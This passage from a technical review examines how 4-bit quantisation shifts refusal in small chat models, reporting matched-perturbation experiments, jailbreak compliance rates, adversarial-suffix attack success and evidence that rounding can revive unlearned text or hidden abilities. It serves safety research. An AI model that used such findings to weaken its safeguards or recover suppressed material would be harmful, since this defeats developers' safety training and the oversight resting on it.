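A net shift in refusal also requires the margins of many prompts to move in the same direction. This could happen if those margins depend on the same weights in similar ways. A build has the same rounding error for every prompt, so the error would then shift most of the margins in the same direction, like the offset b in the linear model of flips.

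The perplexity column is approximate. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) reports that errors accumulate as a tool quantises a model step by step, so the model is no longer at a minimum of the loss and the first-order term is not negligible. The theorem also assumes that perplexity is about equally sensitive to every weight in a layer, but Gong and colleagues' results on small values cast doubt on this.

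### The two shifts at 4 bits

Kaya ran the equivalent experiment for refusal in November 2026, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya pre-registered the study, fixing the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to. The plan was in a private repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders must request the history to check the dates.

The main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights. Kaya tested them in two settings. In the first, Kaya supplied the same eight-token compliant openings as in the 8-bit control and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. In the second, the model began its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. Kaya had used a separate set of 200 prompts to choose which effect to test. Each original model and its 4-bit build answered the same prompts with greedy decoding, and a judge model labelled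 the replies. The table shows the 4-bit shifts in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more compliance.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests, and they had opposite signs. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with a 95% interval for the shift of 2.8 to 9.8 points. Sixty-eight replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. The shift was about as large with two supplied tokens (10.9% to 17.6%) and smaller with none (1.6% to 4.3%). With the generic opening "Sure, here is", the shift was 4.3 points and not significant after correction.

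Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a drop of 10.2 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). When Kaya made the model begin its replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop was only 1.3 points, so the effect seems to depend on how the model opens its reply. The build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests barely changed (17.2% to 16.8%).

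Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Its compliance had risen by 10.0 points on the 200 earlier prompts, but rose by only 3.8 on the 400 new ones. Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank, from −14.5 to −10.3 points. Effects that researchers select because they look large often shrink on new prompts, which is why the second set was needed.

The 8-bit builds, which served as a control, produced no significant shift in either setting.

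### Building errors of the same size

To separate size from pattern, Kaya made altered copies of the rounding error E from each 4-bit build that had shifted. Adding one of these copies to the original weights W gives a matched perturbation. Kaya stored the resulting models at 16 bits, so their weights didn't have to lie on a 4-bit grid.

Three weights from the worked example of rounding show how this works. The Gaussian and shuffled columns each give one possible draw.

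| Original weight | 4-bit value | Sign-reversed | Shuffled | Gaussian | Half-size | Double-size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.0555 | −0.069 |
| 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.006 | −0.006 | −0.004 | 0.0015 | −0.003 |
| 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.0385 | 0.043 |

- The sign-reversed build, W − E, moves every weight as far as rounding did but in the opposite direction.
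- A shuffled build keeps the same errors within each group of 64 but assigns them to different weights.
- A Gaussian build replaces the errors with random values from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the weight matrix has the same error norm as before.
- The half-size and double-size builds, W + ½E and W + 2E, keep the pattern and change only the size.

In the example, the 4-bit, sign-reversed, shuffled and Gaussian errors all have a norm of about 0.00995.

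Kaya also checked the method by adding the unaltered E to the 16-bit weights, which should reproduce the 4-bit build. This gave shifts of +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, close to the +6.2 and −10.3 measured on the real 4-bit builds.

### What the matched perturbations did

The table gives the shift for each build, with 95% intervals in brackets. It also gives the rise in perplexity on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts, converted from Kaya's log-likelihoods.

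| Build | Qwen2.5-3B shift | Perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B shift | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | +15% | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) | +4% |
| Sign-reversed | −3.0 (−6.0 to 0.0) | +14% | +3.7 (−0.2 to 7.8) | +6% |
| Shuffled 1 | +2.7 (−0.9 to 6.2) | +18% | −7.3 (−11.5 to −3.0) | +7% |
| Shuffled 2 | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) | +20% | −1.0 (−5.0 to 3.2) | +7% |
| Shuffled 3 | +0.9 (−2.5 to 4.3) | +17% | −6.0 (−10.0 to −2.0) | +7% |
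| Gaussian 1 | +2.0 (−1.1 to 5.2) | +18% | +6.5 (2.2 to 10.8) | +7% |
| Gaussian 2 | +1.1 (−2.3 to 4.4) | +15% | +0.3 (−3.5 to 4.0) | +7% |
| Gaussian 3 | −2.5 (−5.9 to 0.9) | +19% | +0.8 (−3.2 to 4.8) | +6% |
| Half-size | +2.7 (−0.5 to 5.9) | +3% | −5.8 (−9.2 to −2.2) | +0.5% |
| Double-size | +10.7 (6.4 to 14.9) | +135% | −17.8 (−22.5 to −12.8) | +25% |

The size of the rounding error alone did not set the direction of the shift. The six random builds averaged a shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (−2.1 to 2.8) and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B (−4.0 to 1.8). The real builds differed from those averages by +5.8 points (3.0 to 8.7) and −9.1 points (−12.3 to −5.9), respectively.

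Under the rule Kaya had set for interpreting these results, both shifts counted as specific to the rounding error, because the random average was indistinguishable from zero and the real build differed clearly from that average. The rule also counted a shift as specific if reversing the error clearly reversed the shift. It counted a shift as the model's own lean if the random builds clearly moved the same way as the real build and reversing the error didn't reverse the shift.

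Reversing the sign of the rounding error also reversed the sign of the estimated shift in both models. Neither sign-reversed build differed clearly from its original model, but each differed clearly from its real 4-bit build. Half the difference between the real and sign-reversed builds estimates the part of the shift that changes sign with the error. This part was +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B (2.8 to 6.4) and −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B (−9.1 to −4.9).

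In the scaled builds, the size of the error still mattered when its pattern was fixed. The shift changed almost linearly from the sign-reversed build to the double-size one. With the real rounding error as one unit, the slope was +4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B (3.3 to 5.9) and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B (−8.8 to −5.6).

The half-size Llama build is the clearest example of a change in refusal that a quality check could miss. Its perplexity rose by only 0.5%, which a routine check would probably not catch, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. That is more than half of the real build's shift in compliance, with about an eighth of its rise in perplexity.

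These numbers fit the simple theory quite well. For Qwen2.5-3B, reversing the error left the rise in perplexity almost unchanged, while halving the error cut that rise to about a quarter and the refusal shift to roughly half. For Llama-3.2-3B, reversing the error raised perplexity by 6% instead of 4%, so the change in perplexity has a first-order part too. Together, the first-order and squared parts predict a rise of about 0.7% when the error is halved, close to the 0.5% measured. Doubling the error reduced likelihood in both models more than this calculation predicts, which is unsurprising because the approximation assumes small errors.

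### Is real rounding worse than random error?

The evidence that real rounding does more harm than random error is much weaker than the evidence that the pattern sets the direction. Kaya's intervals come from resampling prompts, so they account for the choice of prompts but treat the six random builds as fixed, although another six could have a different average.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, the shifts from the six random builds have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. If such shifts are normally distributed, a seventh random build would land as far from the random builds' average as the real build did about 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. One Gaussian build moved Llama-3.2-3B by 6.5 points in the opposite direction from the real build, so random errors of this size can also produce substantial shifts.

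Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two of six combinations of model and setting in which the 4-bit build had shifted. This selection makes the real errors look more unusual than they are, because an error chosen for its large effect will tend to stand out from random errors chosen without regard to effect. Kaya also ran a smaller set of four controls for Qwen3-4B with the supplied opening, where the real error had little effect, and all four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

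The size of the rounding error affects how far refusal could move, and its pattern determines whether refusal rises or falls. A build's rounding error may be much like a random draw of weight noise, except that anyone who quantises the same model with the same tool and settings gets the same error.

However, the shuffled Llama builds averaged −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift, while the Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. With three builds of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. But shuffling preserves features of the real error that Gaussian noise lacks, such as each group's average error and the larger errors in groups with a wide range of weights. One of those features might make Llama-3.2-3B more likely to refuse.

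Llama-3.2-3B may also tend to shift in one direction regardless of the rounding error's sign. Averaging the shifts from the real and sign-reversed errors cancels the part that changes sign and leaves −3.3 points (−6.6 to 0.0), up to a third of the total. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same average is +1.6 points. Size and pattern could therefore both contribute to the direction of the shift, with pattern contributing more.

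### Other 4-bit formats

Other quantisation methods provide a more practical test, because people use the resulting builds. Kaya compared several in the same two cases, and the table shows the shifts in percentage points.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
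| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's. MXFP4 left Qwen2.5-3B's rate almost unchanged but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance more than round-to-nearest did. GPTQ had about half the effect of round-to-nearest on Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, although it changed the labels on 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's.

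Storage size doesn't explain these differences. Round-to-nearest with groups of 32 and Q4_K_M both use 5.00 bits per weight, but round-to-nearest moved Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points and Q4_K_M did not. A recipe that keeps some layers at 6 bits averages 4.77 bits per weight and gave a larger shift of 8.0 points. The programs don't seem to be responsible either, because the 16-bit models behaved similarly in llama.cpp and mlx-lm.

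Perplexity doesn't predict the shifts any better. MXFP4 raised perplexity the most in every model. In Qwen2.5-3B the increase was about 30%, but MXFP4 had no measurable effect on harmful continuations there. It did cause the model to continue past the end of its reply and write a made-up next message from the user in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts. The fault persisted when Kaya converted the quantised weights back to 16 bits, so it came from the weights rather than the low-precision arithmetic.

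Kaya also found that round-to-nearest changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its norm, which matches the earlier estimate for 4-bit rounding. The errors were somewhat larger for GPTQ (11%) and MXFP4 (12%). GPTQ's error had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the round-to-nearest error. MXFP4's error was almost unrelated to the round-to-nearest error, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

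For Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap between GPTQ's error and the round-to-nearest error roughly accounts for GPTQ's effect. If only the part of GPTQ's error that points in the same direction as the round-to-nearest error mattered, refusal would shift by about −4 points, close to the measured −5.2. The same calculation predicts a shift of only about −1 point for MXFP4, but the measured shift was −16.0. An error almost unrelated to the round-to-nearest error can therefore shift refusal in the same direction, either by coincidence or because Llama-3.2-3B leans towards refusing. Five quantisation methods and two models are too few to tell which.

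These differences are compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that different methods tend to have large errors on the same texts, because two methods can push the reply to the same borderline prompt in opposite directions.

### Matched perturbations and other behaviour

In a separate experiment, Masud and Shefa (*Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, 2026) found similar effects on a harmless preference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model instructed to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained model gave "panda" as its favourite animal with a probability of 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

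They then quantised the model to 4 bits with HQQ, a method that needs no calibration data, and with NF4. The two rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. HQQ raised the probability to between 61% and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%. When they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64, as Kaya did, the probability ranged from 25% to 77%, depending on the shuffle. The neutrally trained models changed much less, so the errors mainly affected what the model had learned from the sequences.

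All three draws of Gaussian noise lowered the probability, by 1 to 22 points. This doesn't fit a simple linear account, in which the draws would move it in both directions. It may be that almost any kind of damage weakens the preference, and that HQQ's particular error pattern strengthens it enough to outweigh that.

It is unclear how much of this applies to refusal, which developers train directly. Masud and Shefa also trained models on text that openly stated the panda preference, and those models were much steadier, with probabilities between 50% and 53% in the same HQQ and NF4 comparison. However, this training lasted only 9 steps instead of 342, so it changed the weights less, which might explain the stability.

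Experiments on activations show that the answer can also depend on the quantiser. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested abilities rather than refusal. Rounding the activations at one point in a network to 3 bits almost completely removed the models' ability to continue a repeated sequence, while Gaussian noise of the same size left 68% of it. A few very large activations made the rounding steps so wide that many smaller values became zero, which removed information in a way that random noise does not.

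Some quantisation tools first rotate the activations to spread large values across many others. With a full rotation and 4-bit rounding, matched noise did 81% to 121% as much damage as the real error on the same task, so size explained most of the loss. But the type of noise still mattered for stored knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of 777 trivia answers with the real error and 506 with Gaussian noise, at almost the same perplexity. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu kept the size of each individual error and randomised only the signs, the model lost 242. So Gaussian noise with a matched norm is not always a neutral substitute for rounding error, which is another reason to take the difference between Kaya's shuffled and Gaussian builds seriously.

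### How reliable the shifts are

The direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is more certain than its size. The shift was +6.2 points by the judge's labels, +11.0 by those of the classifier Llama Guard 3, and +19.4 by the human labels, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4 for the human estimate. The judge labelled the two builds differently on 101 prompts. By the human labels, only the 4-bit reply was harmful on 34 of these and only the original's on 9. These prompts account for about 4 of the 19 points. The rest comes from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Each of the 25 sampled pairs that the judge had labelled harmless stands for about 16 prompts, so relabelling one reply could move the estimate by almost 3 points.

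Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled the replies blind, seeing each pair in random order without the build names. A second annotator might have labelled some replies differently, especially those cut off at 128 tokens. There are no human labels for Llama-3.2-3B's jailbreak replies or for any of the matched perturbations. The judge was also a 4-bit Qwen model, from the same family as two of the models it judged.

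Abbas and colleagues showed that a judge can create an apparent shift if quantisation changes the judge's error rate. The matched perturbations offer some protection against this because they raised perplexity about as much as real rounding did. A judge that made more mistakes on lower-quality text should therefore have produced similar shifts for all of them. A judge that misread a particular style of reply could still create an apparent shift if only one pattern of weight error produced that style.

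All the matched-perturbation results come from greedy decoding, and the shifts under sampling could be larger or smaller. The models also have only 3 to 4 billion parameters. A larger model might have wider margins and be less affected by the same relative error, but nobody seems to have repeated the refusal test with matched perturbations on larger models.

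## What rounding changes inside the network

The matched perturbations show that the pattern of a build's rounding error can raise or lower refusal, but they don't show what the error disturbs inside the network. There are four main explanations. Rounding might damage the refusal direction, or it might alter a small set of weights that refusal depends on. Calibrated methods might preserve the model's behaviour on harmful requests less well because their sample text contains none. Or rounding might erase the small weight changes that safety training makes. Each explanation has some supporting evidence, but none reliably predicts which builds will refuse less.

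### Damage to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after quantisation. For Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.996 under both LLM.int8() and AWQ. For Llama 3, the similarity was 0.990 under LLM.int8() and 0.994 under AWQ. The direction that best controlled refusal stayed at the same layer and token position. Suppressing it still stopped most refusals, and adding it still made the models refuse harmless requests.

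Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantised models stay safe because they keep the original refusal direction, but they report no refusal rates for those models. Kadadekar found that refusal can fall sharply even when the direction barely changes. The cosine with the original direction was above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. The cosine was also nearly unrelated to how much the wording of a build's refusals changed (a correlation of −0.14), but with only 11 quantised builds, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

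The mismatch between programs in Kadadekar's audit may account for much of the apparent loss of refusal, so there may be less to explain than it seems. The activation measurements don't have this problem, because Kadadekar took them from Hugging Face versions of both the originals and the builds. If a build really refuses about as often as its original, we should expect its refusal direction to be intact.

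A high cosine is also harder to interpret than it looks. Researchers estimate the refusal direction from a sample of prompts, so two samples give slightly different directions even in the same model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for how closely two such estimates should agree:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, split evenly between the two estimates, and d is the number of values in each activation. ρ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, divided by the typical spread of a single value within each group. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer.

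Varshney argues that nobody can interpret the published cosine of 0.996 without knowing how many prompts lie behind it. Chhabra and Khalili describe finding their directions with 128 prompts of each kind. If the cosine comes from those prompts, Varshney's figures for a model of that width suggest that directions from two independent samples would have a cosine between 0.983 and 0.994, so 0.996 is slightly above that range. But this is a lenient standard, because Chhabra and Khalili appear to have used the same prompts before and after quantisation, in which case an unchanged model would score exactly 1.

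Varshney also ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 89 prompts of each kind and simulated rounding. The cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit copy, estimates from two halves of the sample had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the 4-bit change. A cosine of 0.965 is an angle of about 15 degrees, compared with 5 degrees for 0.996. Rounding to 4 bits can therefore turn the refusal direction, at least in a small model, but nobody has shown that a turn of this size changes refusal.

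### How far activations move along the direction

The cosine compares where two directions point. It doesn't show how far a prompt's activations lie along them, which may matter more. Suppose that harmful prompts average 6 along the refusal direction, that harmless prompts average 0, and that the model refuses anything above 4. Rounding could change these values in two ways without turning the direction at all:

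| Change | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference | Cosine with original direction | Typical harmful prompt refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Every prompt shifts by −3 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Every value halves | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No |

A shift that affects every prompt equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Halving the values shortens the difference but doesn't change its direction, which is all that cosine measures. Real models have no single fixed threshold like this one, but the example shows how refusal could collapse while the cosine stays at 1.

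Activations in Varshney's 4-bit copy showed some shrinkage of this kind, reaching about 93% as far along the direction as the original's, compared with 101% at 8 bits. In a separate simulation of a classifier with a fixed threshold, Varshney found that a large shift cut accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% but did not change the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups.

Kaya measured these positions directly by projecting each build's activations, at the point where the model starts generating, onto the original model's refusal direction. Kaya then compared each result with the original model's result on the same prompt. A negative change means that the activations moved away from refusal. The table shows the average changes beside the shifts in compliance, which are in percentage points. The average changes are in the units of each model's activations, so their sizes can't be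 compared between models.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B: projection | Qwen2.5-3B: compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: projection | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Sign-reversed | +0.13 | −3.0 | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| Double-size | −2.16 | +10.7 | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Real 4-bit, in the other setting | −1.42 | −2.3 | +0.11 | 0.0 |

The first two rows are consistent with movement along the refusal direction causing the shifts. Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal and complied more, while Llama-3.2-3B moved slightly towards refusal and complied less. Reversing the error reversed both movements. In Qwen2.5-3B, the movement also grew with the size of the error.

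The other two rows count against this. The double-size error produced Llama-3.2-3B's largest fall in compliance but moved its activations away from refusal. Where the 4-bit builds' behaviour did not change significantly, Llama-3.2-3B's activations moved about as far as before and Qwen2.5-3B's moved further. Two other Qwen2.5-3B builds, one with MXFP4 and one with Gaussian noise, had projections 0.61 and 0.66 lower than the original's without becoming more compliant.

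Across all the builds Kaya tested, those with a lower projection tended to comply more, but the relationship was loose. The rank correlation was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B's 15 builds, which isn't statistically significant, and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B's 14, which is barely significant.

Part of Qwen2.5-3B's movement may be a general response to damage. The real and sign-reversed builds average −0.34, about two fifths of the real build's movement, and the drop under Gaussian noise also suggests this. The average projection can also fall while the refusal rate stays the same, if prompts far from the boundary move and the few borderline ones do not. Since Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, a single projection may miss movement along the others.

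Errors in the attention cache can also push activations along the refusal direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared 3-bit caches in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The error along that direction was about eight times as large in Qwen (7.50) as in Mistral (0.91), mostly because Qwen's overall error was 4.5 times as large.

### Recognising a harmful request

A model might keep its refusal direction but become worse at recognising which requests are harmful. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) tested for this by translating a model's activations just before it replies into words the model is disposed to produce, then counting those related to danger, illegality and refusal. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt produces more such words than a random harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no recognition, and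 1 means perfect separation.

At 8 bits, the score changed by at most 0.011 in all six models. At 4 bits with NF4, it changed by at most 0.006 in Gemma-2-9B and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B. That model's rate of harmful replies nevertheless fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also counted words that signal willingness to help. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, 4-bit rounding shifted these words towards harmful prompts, and they call this the main vulnerability of quantised models. Their behavioural tests don't support that, since the share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B. Rounding can evidently change what these probes detect without making the replies more harmful.

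### Whether refusal depends on a few weights

Rounding could do outsized damage if refusal relied on a small part of the network. According to Chhabra and Khalili's summary of *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the components of a chat model that matter for safety make up only a small share of the model.

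Sparsity makes a behaviour more sensitive to random error because there are fewer errors to cancel each other out. Suppose that k weights contribute equally to a refusal and that each contribution has an independent random error. The total contribution grows in proportion to k, but the total error typically grows in proportion to √k, so the relative error is proportional to 1/√k. Concentrating the same refusal in 10,000 weights instead of a million would make it ten times as sensitive.

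Kadadekar tested whether the relevant parts of the network also receive more error. In each layer examined, Kadadekar labelled as "safety-associated" the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Across the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing one bit roughly doubles rounding error, so those neurons effectively had about half a bit less precision.

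The extra error didn't predict which builds failed, since it was about as large in builds that kept refusing as in those that Kadadekar classed as dangerous (p = 0.98). This isn't surprising if the measured losses of refusal are partly due to the mismatch between programs, because rounding may not have caused the differences that the probe was used to explain.

The 1.39 may also be unrelated to safety. Neurons with large activations tend to show both large differences between any two sets of prompts and large errors. If neurons selected for distinguishing two harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, also had about 1.4 times the usual error, the result would reflect the size of the activations. Some of the originally selected neurons may also detect the subject of a request without affecting whether the model refuses it.

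Kadadekar's remaining two probes were even less informative, and neither separated the dangerous builds from the others. One measured how uncertain a model was about the first token of its reply, and the other measured more general changes in its confidence.

### What the calibration text leaves out

With E = Ŵ − W for the rounding error, the change in a layer's output that GPTQ tries to minimise on its calibration text can be written as

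‖(W − Ŵ)X‖² = Σ λₖ ‖E uₖ‖²

The uₖ are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, chosen so that the activations in the calibration text are uncorrelated along them, and λₖ is the total squared activation along each one. When λₖ is small, a weight error along that direction adds little to the layer's output error. For example, if λ is 100 for one direction and 1 for another, an error of 1 along the second adds the same amount as an error of 0.1 along the first. When GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for earlier rounding, it can therefore reduce the output error by moving weight error from directions with large λₖ to directions with small λₖ.

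The directions involved in refusal might be rare in this sense in ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests and even fewer refusals. Plain pre-training text also lacks the chat markers just before a reply, where the model has to decide whether to refuse. AWQ should be less affected, because it doesn't adjust some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others.

Kaya's builds fit the first part of this argument. Both calibrated methods used 128 short passages of the tool's default text. GPTQ changed Llama-3.2-3B's weights more than round-to-nearest did, as we would expect if it allows larger errors where its sample produces little activation. It also raised perplexity on the model's own harmless replies slightly more (4.4% versus 3.9%), so the sample may not have represented even harmless chat very well.

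But missing calibration data can't be the main cause of the shifts Kaya measured. Round-to-nearest uses no calibration data, and it produced a larger shift in Llama-3.2-3B than AWQ or GPTQ. Calibration text is at most one of several influences on the pattern of the rounding error.

The most direct test would be to quantise a model twice with GPTQ, once with general text and once with harmful requests and refusals added, and compare the two builds. Chhabra and Khalili ran a similar comparison for pruning. They deleted half of each model's weights with Wanda, a method that keeps weights which are large and which meet large activations in the calibration data. One calibration set contained harmful AdvBench requests with Llama 2's refusals, and the other contained general instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out. The table gives attack success rates on 100 other AdvBench requests,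 according to a keyword test:

| Model | Prompts | Original | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | With adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | With adversarial suffix | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Calibrating on refusals made little difference on plain requests but cut the success of adversarial suffixes by roughly half or more. The gaps are only about ten replies in a hundred, and the calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the advantage might be smaller on other prompts. Pruning also does more damage than 4-bit rounding. The result makes the calibration argument plausible for GPTQ but doesn't establish it.

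The same experiment is some evidence against the idea that damage to the refusal direction causes the loss. The models calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better, but their refusal directions had changed more. The cosine between the new and original directions was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.73 for Llama 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.90 for the models calibrated on general instructions. These figures may exaggerate the change, because some of them compare directions from different layers or token positions, which lowers the cosine. Even so, they don't support Chhabra and Khalili's claim that a changed direction is associated with less safety.

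### Whether rounding erases small updates

Safety training may change individual weights by less than one rounding step. If the weights before and after safety training round to the same values, quantisation would undo the training.

The best evidence for this idea comes from machine unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge, and models unlearned with these four kept on average 21% of the targeted material at full precision but 83% after 4-bit rounding.

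The Harry Potter results for one of these methods are below. A higher score means the model reproduces more of the text it should have forgotten, or knows more of the related material it should have kept.

| Model | Forgotten text, 16-bit | Forgotten text, 8-bit | Forgotten text, 4-bit | Kept knowledge, 16-bit | Kept knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
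| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

At 4 bits, the model scored about the same after unlearning as before it, even on knowledge that the unlearning had damaged by accident. The model that never saw the novels gained nothing from rounding, so the recovered text must have remained in the unlearned model's weights. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave almost the same results as round-to-nearest.

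Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding. Unlearning methods use very low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, and so barely change the weights. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Weights changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% didn't change at all. They report that more than 99.9% of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

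That last figure overstates the overlap in a normal build. Mishra and Mehreen calculated a step size of 0.268 from the full range of the model's weights, whereas real tools set a separate step for each small group of weights. If Llama 2's weights are about as large as Llama 3's, a typical 4-bit step is 0.003 to 0.006. With steps of 0.268, most weights would round to one or two values and the model would hardly work.

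### Why identical values don't prove erasure

Even a very high overlap doesn't show that an update has disappeared. The calculation that follows is an original one, not a published result.

Rounding the ten weights 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 0.019 to the nearest multiple of 0.02 turns five into 0 and five into 0.02, for an average of 0.010. If training raises every original weight by 0.002, a tenth of the rounding step, only one weight crosses the boundary at 0.010, moving from 0.009 to 0.011. Its stored value jumps by a full step, from 0 to 0.02, while the other nine stored values stay the same. The average stored value rises to 0.012, the same 0.002 increase as before rounding.

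In general, if weights lie evenly across the rounding steps, a change δ that is smaller than the step s moves a weight to a new value with probability p = δ/s. The average change is p × s = δ, so rounding preserves it. What rounding adds is noise, with a standard deviation of s√(p(1 − p)) per weight:

| Number of weights changed by 0.002 | Total change | Noise added by rounding (s = 0.02) | Noise as a share of the change |
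|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 300% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.6 | 3% |

An update that works through many weights should therefore survive, even though 90% of the stored values stay the same. This also applies to changes as small as those Mishra and Mehreen measured. With a step of 0.006, only about 0.5% of weights would get a new value, and the noise in each weight would be about 14 times the change. Summed over a million weights that all push in the same direction, the noise would be only about 1.4% of the total change.

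The argument fails in some cases:

- If a behaviour depends on a few weights, there is too little averaging, and rounding may erase the update or greatly exaggerate it.
- If the weights already sit on the 4-bit grid before training, every one of them starts at the centre of a step. A change of less than half a step then vanishes completely. This could happen if someone fine-tunes a model released in a 4-bit format and then rounds it back to the same grid.
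- If the effect of an update isn't proportional to its size, preserving the average change may not preserve the behaviour.

Later papers on unlearning mostly assume that rounding erases small changes. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts an edit as surviving if it is at least half a rounding step, and concentrates the edits in a few layers so that more of them reach that size. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also makes larger changes, by training only a small set of added parameters. The half-step rule would count none of the changes in the example above as surviving, although their average survives rounding.

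Larger updates do help. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, one method's 4-bit score for reproducing the novels fell from 66.0 to 0. But a larger change would also withstand random noise better, so this result doesn't show that rounding had erased the smaller updates.

### Another way for forgotten text to return

If averages survive rounding, the unlearning results need another explanation. The unlearning update may still be present but no longer work. The update is a very small change tuned to a particular full-precision network, and rounding to 4 bits moves each weight by about 0.001 to 0.002, some 30 to 60 times as far as the average update. The update may not suppress the same text in the altered network. Tice and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, because random noise also restored abilities that their models had been trained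 to hide.

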